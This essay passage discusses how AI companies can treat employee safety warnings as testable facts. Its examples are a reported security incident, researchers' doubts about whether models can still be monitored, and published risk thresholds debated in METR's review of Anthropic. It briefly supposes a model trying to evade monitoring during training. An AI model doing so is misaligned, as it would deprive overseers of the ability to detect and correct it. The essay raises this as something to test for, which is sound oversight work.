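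The objection does apply to disagreements about strategy. An employee who thinks the company should not sell to the military deserves protection from reprisals for saying so, and perhaps an explanation, but the company has no hidden fact to investigate. The same is true of much of the argument over how fast to develop AI.

It is less convincing for the rest. Aschenbrenner said he had reported a security incident, and whether it happened is a question of fact. The three dismissed researchers were concerned about whether OpenAI could still monitor its models, which an evaluator can test. An employee may also know that the company has broken its own published rules. These concerns are closer to the doctors' warnings, and a company can establish the facts without settling whether AI will eventually cause a catastrophe.

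Managers also have an interest in describing a factual warning as a difference of opinion. Roylance said the anaesthetists' concern was a clinical matter for the clinicians to resolve. It would help to ask anyone who raises a concern what they have seen, what they expect to happen next, and what evidence would change their mind. If a researcher predicts that a model will try to evade monitoring during training, the company can look for that behaviour.

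Developers have tried to do this on a larger scale by setting thresholds in advance, so that a given result triggers stronger safeguards. Thresholds reduce the room for argument but do not remove it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could publish that disagreement under its own name, whereas an Anthropic employee with the same view would have had to persuade the company first or risk the consequences of going public.
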